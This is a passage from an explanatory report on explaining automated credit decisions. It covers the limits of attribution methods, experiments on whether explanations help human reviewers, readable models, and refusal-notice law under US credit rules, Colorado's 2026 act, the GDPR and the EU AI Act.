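A coin toss already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both. If a rule recognizes every falling model at least 90% of the time, there are rising models that it recognizes at most 10% of the time. The same limit applies to telling a feature that matters near the applicant from one that doesn't. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain entry criteria had no effect on the survival results, an inference that isn't safe in general.

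The theorem covers the worst case, so attributions can still work on simpler models, and they are reliable for linear ones. It doesn't apply to the yes-or-no loan model because a flag has no range of values. A lender can also force its model never to lower the risk score as card use rises, which rules out model B. That would establish the direction of the effect, but an attribution still couldn't show whether a small reduction in card use would help. The outputs of tree ensembles rise and fall in steps, so these models don't meet the theorem's formal conditions exactly, but the table could describe two of them equally well.

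The researchers ran experiments to see how often the worst case occurs. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and tested whether explanation methods could identify which direction of change would raise the output and whether a feature mattered locally. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME, which use only the model's behavior near the case, did much better on some of the tabular datasets but failed on others. The experiments included no tree ensembles, so they don't measure how SHAP performs on the models that lenders most often use for tabular data.

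### Asking the model directly

All of this applies to someone who has only the attributions. Someone who can run the model can set card use to 50% and look at the score. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend working this way, by defining the question first and then querying the model until the question is answered.

They also calculate how many queries this takes. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, with both measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The analyst tries values at random to find out whether raising the feature by up to 5% can change the output by at least 1%. For one feature, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting such an effect after five runs, with no false alarms. For ten features that can all change together, it takes about 20,000 runs, because the number of combinations grows so fast with each added feature. A tree ensemble has no limit on how fast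 its output changes, but the output changes only at split points, so an engineer can cover every possible value of one feature by testing one value between each pair of neighboring splits.

A direct test, such as clearing a flag in the loan model, shows only the effect of that change. It doesn't divide the 70 points among the flags, but the applicant may not need that. The main weakness is that someone has to think of each change to test. In a model with hundreds of features, attributions remain a sensible way to decide what to test first.

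### Choosing among defensible explanations

So far, the person choosing the explanation method has wanted to find out how the model works. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context, and they think post-hoc explanations are useful there, for example when engineers look for errors in their own model. They argue that the situation changes when a refused applicant may use the explanation to challenge the company that wrote it. The company then has a reason to prefer explanations that are hard to contest, and it controls four things that affect the result:

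- the explanation method
- the method's settings, such as how LIME weights nearby cases
- the model itself, since many equally accurate models give different explanations
- the reference data

None of these choices requires saying anything false. On the German loan data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant, all of them true of the model. When they switched from boosted trees to logistic regression, fewer than half of the counterfactuals for a typical applicant still worked, even though both models had reached the same decision. In another example, changing the reference data from everyone to the person's own group shifted almost all of the importance from one feature to another.

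Suppose the lender in the loan model buys its debt figures from a supplier with a history of errors and would rather applicants didn't look into them. It can compare the refused applicant with the approved applicants closest to the threshold, who all have heavy debts. This comparison assigns 0 points to debts and 40 to the missed payment. The letter gives one reason, "recent missed payment", and the lender can point out that comparing applicants with those who narrowly passed is one of the CFPB's own methods. The applicant never learns that correcting the debt figure would also have reversed the decision.

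A company willing to deceive can go further by building models that mislead explanation methods. An examiner with access to the code might detect that. Bordt and colleagues consider the honest-looking choices harder to police, since an examiner who finds a reasonable baseline has no objective grounds for insisting on another. They advise examiners who can query the model to ignore the company's explanations and test the model's decisions directly, such as by comparing approval rates between groups on data they choose. If a company's discretion is unacceptable, they suggest requiring a readable model instead.

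They go too far when they say that explanations are useless once an examiner can query the model. A letter that tells an applicant to pay down credit cards makes a claim that one run of the model can disprove, and an examiner who collects such letters can count how many are false. Their argument is strongest where running the model can't settle the question, such as which of two true reasons to list first or which of 100 true counterfactuals to give. A regulator could reduce the lender's freedom in these choices by requiring it to fix its method, settings and reference data before it sees the applications, and to record any later change. The lender could still pick a convenient method at the start, but not a new one for each applicant who complained.

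## Whether explanations or simpler models help people decide

Companies often justify explanations by saying that reviewers will use them to catch the system's mistakes. An explanation can describe the model accurately and still not help reviewers catch mistakes, so researchers test for this separately by having people decide cases with and without explanations. Explanations often make people more confident and sometimes slow them down. They improve accuracy less often, and in several experiments they made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

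### Accepting advice and catching errors

Reviewers' overall accuracy can stay the same even when the number of model errors they catch changes. Suppose the lender's model is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, reviewers follow it in 68 of those 80 cases and overrule it in 10 of the 20 where it is wrong, so they get 78 right. With explanations, they trust it more. They follow it in 72 of the 80 cases but overrule only 6 of its 20 mistakes. They still get 78 right, but they miss 14 of the model's errors instead of 10.

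Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a similar pattern with 1,626 online participants. People judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as a person, so that each could correct the other. For the beer reviews, average accuracy was:

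| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence | 89% |
| The same, with the most influential words highlighted | 88% |

The AI's advice helped people, but adding highlights did not help them further. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, it made them slightly more accurate in those cases, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes for themselves.

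The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for the opposite answer when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but they still had to work out the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

Earlier studies, including one on loan defaults, had reported that explanations helped. Bansal and colleagues point out that in all the recent ones they reviewed, the AI alone did better than the people it was helping. An explanation can then raise accuracy just by leading people to follow the AI, so the improvement doesn't show that they can spot its mistakes.

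In two studies, explanations didn't meaningfully improve people's accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people got 37.0% of a difficult task right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, but the explanation still raised their confidence. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done better by always following it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model made people rely on predictions more without meaningfully changing their accuracy. Much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions.

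### Experiments with fraud analysts

Online participants may not behave like professional reviewers, so Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested three fraud analysts on real transactions from an online retailer. All the transactions had uncertain scores from the retailer's model, and half were fraudulent. The analysts got 62% right using only the transaction data, but 51% when they also saw the model's score, about the same as guessing. Adding an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for trees, raised accuracy to between 57% and 60%, but this improvement over the score alone wasn't statistically significant. Seeing the score cut the average decision time from 60 seconds to 45.

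In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15% and let the analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague. They also measured the revenue lost to wrong decisions, because approving a fraudulent purchase costs the retailer more than refusing a genuine one. As controls, they used two sets of fake explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address. Each row of the table covers 500 transactions.

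| Shown to the analysts | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
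| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

This time the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. The real explanations slowed them down again and led to no better revenue or accuracy than the fake ones. The analysts could tell the real explanations from the fake ones, since they were less confident with the fake ones, but this didn't improve their decisions. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, even though the retailer lost the most revenue when they used LIME.

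The analysts also caught less fraud with explanations than with the score alone, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. At a fraud rate of 15%, 500 transactions contain only about 75 frauds, too few to detect a drop of ten percentage points reliably. Another weakness is that the analysts saw the fake explanations last, after they had had time to learn to ignore explanations.

A larger study makes it less likely that these results came from three unusual analysts. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets, some about credit and one containing real transactions. Participants saw a score and, except in the control condition, a chart of Shapley values with reason codes. The researchers compared eight versions of Shapley values,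 which differed in how they filled in absent features. None improved participants' performance, but explanations consistently raised their confidence.

### When explanations help

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. On this scale, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

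Who was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for three tasks, including these two:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

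Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. If a lender's model predicts defaults better than its staff do, letting staff overrule it freely may therefore make decisions less accurate. The lender could still want staff to check information the model doesn't have, such as whether a payslip is forged.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their work in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find 420 papers on generative AI and combine their results. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. This time, people gained more from the AI when it gave an explanation. The researchers call this result exploratory because the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. They also excluded simple predictive models, so the update offers little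 evidence about credit scores.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it compared the same kind of advice with and without a written explanation. The explanation raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, with a plausible range from 0% to 33%. Accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 points with another.

The type of explanation may matter too. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people each decide eight loan applications. Explanations based on features didn't make them more accurate than other kinds of AI assistance did. Counterfactual explanations improved accuracy and made people rely on the AI more when it was right, even though participants found them harder to understand. This is encouraging for lenders, although the online participants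 have less experience than loan officers.

Explanations are most likely to help when they give people information they couldn't have worked out themselves. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed the review experiments by Bansal and colleagues together with a study on detecting deceptive text, where explanations had reliably helped. It found that the tasks differed greatly in how much the explanations added to what people could already do. Anyone can tell that a beer review is negative, but few people know which words indicate that a hotel review is fake. The paper recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that fill the gaps. A reviewer can already see the loan applicant's heavy debts and missed payment, so a chart of the attributions for these factors may add little. A warning that the two together add 30 points could be more useful.

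### Data scientists and SHAP charts

Model validators and developers have more training than most reviewers, but they also misread explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Some used SHAP charts of a boosted-tree model, and others used a readable model with its own charts. The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, which made the predictions jump at that age.

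The participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only four noticed the problem with age. One of the others saw that being 38 had the largest positive effect on income and couldn't explain why, but decided it made sense. Some participants trusted the tools partly because the tools were popular.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about it or to rate it unready for use. About two thirds of all participants rated the model's readiness above neutral. A company that asks its validators whether an explanation "looks reasonable" may therefore learn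 little about the model.

### Showing people the formula

Showing reviewers the model itself instead of an explanation doesn't necessarily help them either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices in New York. Most participants got a suggested price from a simple formula that used either two features or eight. Some of them saw the formula, and others saw only its result. The suggested price for nearly every apartment was the same across these groups, so any difference in their behavior came from what they could see. Some of the experiments also had a comparison group that got no suggested price.

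People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting its suggestions. But they followed those suggestions no more closely than people with a hidden eight-feature formula followed theirs, even though following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula's workings corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the odd layout, and two later experiments supported this. When people gave their own estimate before seeing the formula, those who could see its workings corrected its mistakes better than before. When a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the workings almost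 disappeared.

A lender could have reviewers record their own view of an application before the score appears, and also use software to flag applications unlike those in the training data. It can test whether this works by planting known errors in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch, as long as it stops the planted cases before they reach a customer. It would need nearly 400 planted errors for each review procedure to distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 60%. Asking reviewers whether they like the explanations is easier, but the fraud experiments show that their answers can be misleading.

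### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that companies should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. Her reason, as Kaur and colleagues summarize it, is that such an explanation may not faithfully represent the model. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be a copy of it, so anything simpler has to leave something out or get something wrong. If a readable model makes the decision itself, no separate explanation is needed. The argument concerns accountability more than reviewers' performance, so the apartment experiments don't refute it. A validator who has weeks to study a formula can find errors that a reviewer with one minute per case would miss.

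The oldest readable models in lending are scorecards, which only add up points. A clerk can check the scorecard 10 + 35D + 25L by hand, and it makes the same decisions as the loan model. But it scores applicants with only one of the two flags 15 points too high. This doesn't matter if the lender only approves or refuses loans, but the lender would overcharge those applicants if it also used the score to set interest rates.

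Monotonic constraints make a complex model partly readable. The developer specifies that the risk score may never fall when a certain feature rises and everything else stays the same. While building the trees, the software rejects any split that would break this rule and limits later branches so that they can't break it either. The loan formula already meets this condition for debts and missed payments. A constraint on U would rule out the version that replaces D with 2D − U, in which nearly full cards lower the score, but not the copy that uses U in place of D. A constraint can make the model less accurate if the real pattern changes direction, for example if people who never use their cards default more often than light users.

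### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine is a more flexible readable model. It adds up one curve for each feature and a small table or surface for some pairs of features:

Score = average score + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Training works as in gradient boosting, except that each tree may use only one feature and the software takes the features in turn. Adding up all the trees for one feature gives a curve that a person can plot. The software then does the same for the pairs of features that explain most of the remaining error.

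The loan model fits this form exactly. With curves for D and L that average zero over all applicants, the refused applicant's score is:

| Term | Points for the applicant | Points for others |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| Debt payments | +17.5 | −17.5 without heavy debts |
| Missed payment | +12.5 | −12.5 without a missed payment |
| Debts and missed payment together | +7.5 | +7.5 with neither, −7.5 with only one |
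| Total | 70 | |

The interventional Shapley values were 21.25 for debts and 16.25 for the missed payment, because SHAP divides the 7.5 points for the pair equally. Here the interaction has its own row, and a reader can also work out the effect of a change. Without heavy debts, the applicant would lose 35 points in the second row and 15 in the fourth, which gives the correct score of 20.

People seem to find such charts easier to read than SHAP charts. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, participants who used a readable model of this kind answered questions about the charts more accurately and with less mental effort. They were also more skeptical of the model when the researchers had rearranged the feature names. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a tool that lets developers edit the curves. Seven data scientists tried it on a model trained on LendingClub loans.

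### The cost in accuracy

Researchers disagree on how much accuracy a company loses by choosing a readable model. Jesus and colleagues write that simpler models are generally much less accurate than tree ensembles and neural networks, but they cite no comparison. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey Rudin co-wrote, says instead that simple and accurate models exist for many real datasets. The Rashomon effect makes this plausible, since some of the many equally good models may be simple.

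On the income data that Kaur and colleagues used, the readable model was right 90.7% of the time and the boosted trees 90.4%. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 classification tasks from drug research, where opaque ensembles were more accurate but the loss of accuracy from using a readable model was limited. It also describes a study of public policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and readability, and did not find readable models inherently more explainable. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, consider the evidence on how readable models compare with each other limited.

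None of these results comes from loans, so a lender should train both a readable model and an opaque one on its own data. In the loan model, curves for single features explain 89% of the variation in scores, and adding the pair explains the rest. For a real portfolio, the lender can estimate the difference in performance in dollars. If the opaque model would prevent 20 more defaults a year at $10,000 each, choosing the readable one costs $200,000 a year. The lender can compare this with the cost of producing and testing explanations for the opaque model.

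### Where readable models stop being readable

A sum of curves becomes hard to read when it has many terms. A model with 30 features has 30 curves and 435 possible pairs of features. Developers can limit the number of pairs, but even 30 curves may be too many for a reviewer. In the first two apartment experiments, people who saw the full eight-feature formula made larger errors than any other group given a model, both in predicting the model's suggestions and in estimating the prices of ordinary apartments.

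Training still divides an effect arbitrarily between correlated features. If the lender trains an explainable boosting machine with both D and U, training on the features in turn would split the 17.5 points for debts about equally between them. The chart would then show 8.75 points for debts, 8.75 for full cards and 12.5 for the missed payment, which would rank first. The scores would be correct and the chart would be faithful to the model, which does use card balances. But flattening the card curve to edit the model would also halve the effect of heavy debts. Data scientists can easily overlook such overlap. Kaur and colleagues had included education twice in their data, in two formats, and only three of the 11 participants noticed.

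Readable models also need features that mean something to a person. A curve for one pixel's brightness explains nothing about a photograph of a damaged car, and the meaning of a word in a claimant's letter depends on the words around it. A language model can instead be limited to extracting facts from documents, with a fixed formula making the decision, which also makes the decision easier to replay. If the model extracts an applicant's income, a reviewer can check it against the payslip, although nobody can see how the model found it.

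## What the person affected must be told

A formula that a lender's staff can read helps a refused applicant only if the lender explains the decision. US law requires lenders to give refused applicants the main reasons, or at least tell them that they can ask for those reasons. European law lets people ask how an automated decision about them was made. Both laws require the real reasons, so a plausible but false explanation violates either, but they differ in how much else the person must be told.

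### Specific reasons under US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving all the information it normally uses. If it refuses the loan, its adverse action notice must give specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to get them. The regulation, as quoted by BankersOnline, a website for bank compliance staff, requires the "principal reason(s)". A lender can't simply cite its internal policies or say that the applicant's score wasn't good enough. A letter that reported only a score of 70 and a threshold of 50 would therefore break the rule.

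The CFPB's official commentary adds three requirements:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- If a scoring system led to the refusal, the reasons must relate only to factors in that system.
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

These requirements rule out the letter that gave nearly full cards as the reason. The applicant's cards are at 91% of their limit, but the formula doesn't score card balances. Adding the cards to a list that already contains the two real reasons would break the same rule. A lender could do this by accident if it took its reasons from conditional SHAP values, which attribute part of the result to the card flag. Interventional SHAP values attribute none of it to the flag, which is a strong legal argument for basing refusal letters on them.

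It is harder to say whether a lender has left out a principal reason. The commentary accepts comparing the applicant with people who narrowly passed, and this comparison gives only the missed payment as a reason. But the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant's debts had been lower, so the applicant could argue that debts were a principal reason too. The commentary doesn't resolve this conflict, but a lender can avoid it by listing both reasons.

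The reasons must also come from the step the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the scoring model but an employee then refuses the loan, the letter must give the factors the employee reviewed, even if the model also scored some of them. If the score falls in a gray band that triggers an employee review, and the lender then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both steps. A lender therefore needs a decision trace that shows which step caused the refusal.

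The commentary distinguishes scoring systems from judgmental ones, in which a person weighs the applicant's record. A language model that reads an application and answers "decline" doesn't fit either category well. Either way, the letter has to give the factors that actually counted, and the model's reasoning text is weak evidence of what those were. A lender that copies this text into its letters without testing it could give applicants false reasons.

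### Reasons for the score and reasons for the refusal

A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), requires a lender that relies on information from outside sources to disclose that it did so. If the lender used a credit score in refusing the loan, it must also give the applicant that score and up to four key factors that hurt the score. It may list a fifth if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of the key factors.

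The CFPB treats these key factors separately from the reasons for the refusal, and giving one list doesn't satisfy the duty to give the other, though lenders can easily confuse the two. If a lender refused a loan because the applicant's credit report showed late payments, the letter has to give late payments as the reason. Saying only that the lender refused the applicant after checking a credit report isn't enough.

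Suppose the lender also used a score bought from a credit bureau as an extra check. Bureau scores usually take card use into account, so "card balances close to the limit" could correctly appear among the factors that hurt the bureau's score. The same phrase would be false as a reason for the 70 from the lender's own formula. The applicant might get both lists in one envelope, so the lender should label them clearly.

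### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB used to have guidance specifically about AI. In Circular 2022-03, it explained that a lender may not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders not to pick the nearest phrase from the bureau's sample checklist if the phrase didn't describe the real reason. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, but many compliance guides still cite the two circulars as current.

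The circulars only interpreted Regulation B, so the basic duty is unchanged. Neither the regulation nor its commentary has an exception for models that are hard to explain. A lender that can't work out why its neural network refused someone must still give that person the actual reasons.

The withdrawal has more effect on how detailed the stated reasons need to be. In the 2023 circular, the bureau said that if a lender cuts a customer's credit because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" is too vague a reason, and it expected details such as the type of business. The remaining commentary accepts phrases as brief as "length of residence". A lender that uses unusual data now has more room to argue that a broad phrase is enough, although the reason it gives must still be specific.

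The bureau also changed Regulation B in April 2026. Its proposal for those changes covered neutral-looking policies that hurt protected groups, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. It did not change the notice rules, and in August 2026 the CFPB's commentary still contained all the requirements described above.

### Colorado's law from January 2027

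Federal notice rules cover credit, but not most decisions about hiring or housing. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 and replaced it in 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. It covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cautioned that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law, but on November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected it to start on time.

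The law applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision, which means that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A company has to tell people beforehand that it uses such a system, but a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to provide:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it
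- instructions for finding out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used
- an explanation of the person's rights to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision

Companies have to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to overturn the decision. They must also look at the underlying evidence and not simply default to the system's output, and they need enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output. The right to correct data covers facts but not scores or predictions. The loan applicant could dispute the missed payment, but could not demand that the lender change the 70 to a 40.

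The act doesn't clearly require the company to give the person those principal factors, but the state's rules may. The law firm Fisher Phillips reports that under the rules proposed in August, a company would violate the law if it couldn't give the principal reasons for an adverse result. An employer whose software vendor couldn't supply those reasons would have to stop using the software for decisions in Colorado.

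The state's revised draft, from October, would require a company to name each source of data, such as a particular credit bureau, and to give people their final score on request. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Chamber wants companies to disclose only categories of sources and data, partly because scores could help someone reverse-engineer a model. But each applicant would get only their own score, which reveals little about a real model.

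The Chamber also objects that the draft would have the state presume a system's output influenced a decision whenever an employee saw the output and the decision agrees with it. The Chamber argues that this penalizes a reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion. A reviewer can do so, but the company can rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. Without the presumption, a company could avoid the law by having someone click "confirm" on every refusal. In the loan applicant's case, the lender would need evidence of what employee 118 read before confirming the decision at noon to rebut the presumption.

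The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by January 1, 2027, and the final rules may differ from these drafts. According to Crenshaw, the state has said it will concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Only the attorney general can enforce the act's disclosure duties, and a refused applicant can't sue under the act. Until 2030, companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement.

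Lenders can combine the Colorado notice with the federal one, but the federal notice counts only if it also meets the state's requirements. A letter that said only "high debt payments; recent missed payment" wouldn't meet them because it would omit the model's role and the applicant's rights under state law. The Colorado act also doesn't cover fraud prevention decisions, so someone whose transaction triggers a false fraud alert may get no explanation under it.

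California's new rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day but apply to fewer systems. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they cover a system only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. The lender's refusal would fall outside the rules if employee 118 knew how to interpret the score, analyzed it with the other relevant information, and had the authority to change the result. When the rules apply, people can ask how the system processed their information and what output it produced. Businesses must also let people opt out or appeal to a person, with some exceptions.

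### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The European Union has no general equivalent of the US reason codes. People there get explanations mainly under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data in every sector. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

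A company can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the company must let the person get human intervention, express a point of view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

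These rights would be easy to avoid if one company calculated the score and another made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this problem in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after getting a score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could face a lender that didn't know how the score worked and an agency that had no duty to explain it.

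Our lender calculates its own score, so the case doesn't match exactly. But if employee 118 approves whatever the model recommends, the applicant has a good argument that the decision was solely automated. If the employee examines the payslips and regularly overrules the model, Article 22 probably doesn't apply. A record of how long each review took and how often reviewers disagreed with the model would be useful evidence for either side.

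### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The most detailed ruling on what a company must explain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order, arguing that trade secrets protected it from saying more. It had told CK that it calculated her score by giving certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019, an Austrian court found that this explanation didn't let her understand the score. The company then provided nothing further, but the city authority responsible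 for enforcing the ruling decided the company had already done enough. CK went to court again.

The score and other information that Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK showed that she had very good credit. If that was true, the phone operator had no reason to refuse her. The Vienna court saw clear signs that Dun & Bradstreet had described something other than the profiling that led to the refusal.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that the company should disclose:

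- the personal data it had used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after CK's, so that CK could check whether the company had used the rule it described. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required all this.

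The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It relied partly on the article's purpose, because people can't effectively contest an automated decision unless they understand why the company made it. The explanation must therefore cover the result in their own case and let them tell which of their personal data the company used. The word "actually" makes this close to a legal requirement of faithfulness, so a plausible account of some other calculation doesn't satisfy it, even if every step in that account is correct.

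The court did not adopt the expert's list as a general standard. It ruled that a company can't meet its duty merely by sending a complex mathematical formula or by describing every step in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible. Sending an applicant all 500 trees of a boosted ensemble would fail this test. The loan formula has only four terms, so printing it with definitions of D and L might help some applicants, but many would still need an explanation in words. The court also held that a complex model doesn't excuse a company from explaining its decisions.

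The judges suggested that the Vienna court could instead find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, so an investigator can check it by running the model again with the changed data. In the loan example, the lender could tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if their debt payments had been $2,000 a month, or 40% of their income, instead of $2,250.

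The court left the Vienna judges to decide whether this would be enough in CK's case. It didn't specify how many changes a company has to describe or who should choose them. A lender could mention only the missed payment, which the applicant can't undo, and leave out the debts. That counterfactual would be true, but it would hide part of the data the model used, so it probably wouldn't meet the court's standard. A lender would be safer describing a change in each feature that affected the decision.

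The court held that CK was entitled to see the profile behind the refusal. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain how it had arrived at that profile and why it differed from the favorable score it had sent her. Other companies could also give explanations that contradict their decisions if one team makes decisions with the current model while another writes explanations from an older version. Storing the model version with each decision makes this mistake easier to avoid and to detect.

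### Trade secrets and checking the explanation

Dun & Bradstreet's trade secret argument could have defeated the right to an explanation, since most companies regard their scoring methods as confidential. Austrian law generally denied people access to their personal data when doing so would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow this general exclusion. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see.

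The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the year of scores that the expert wanted. A court could use it to check an explanation without publishing the model, by examining the formula and comparable cases in private, confirming that the explanation matches them, and giving the applicant only the explanation.

Colorado gives companies more say over what to withhold. A business can withhold a trade secret as long as it tells the consumer that it has withheld something. The consumer can complain to the attorney general, but the act doesn't require each dispute to go to someone who can inspect the withheld information.

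The European procedure still depends on someone starting it. CK had reason to be suspicious because she was refused a €10 contract and told that her credit was very good. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a false explanation that was consistent with the refusal, she might never have noticed. The loan applicant would have the same difficulty with a letter about nearly full cards, since the balances really are high.

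### Whether Article 86 already applies

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of the high-risk systems listed in the act's Annex III, apart from those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems for assessing people's creditworthiness, for hiring, and for pricing life and health insurance. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the company that used the system to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

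The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. It matters most when the GDPR's right doesn't apply because a person took part in the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies from Agent Liability EU, notes that Article 86 covers decisions made with a human in the loop. If employee 118 reviewed the loan application carefully, the applicant might have no claim under Article 22 of the GDPR but could still have one under Article 86. The right offers less to people affected by fraud alerts, because the creditworthiness entry in the Act's list of high-risk systems excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

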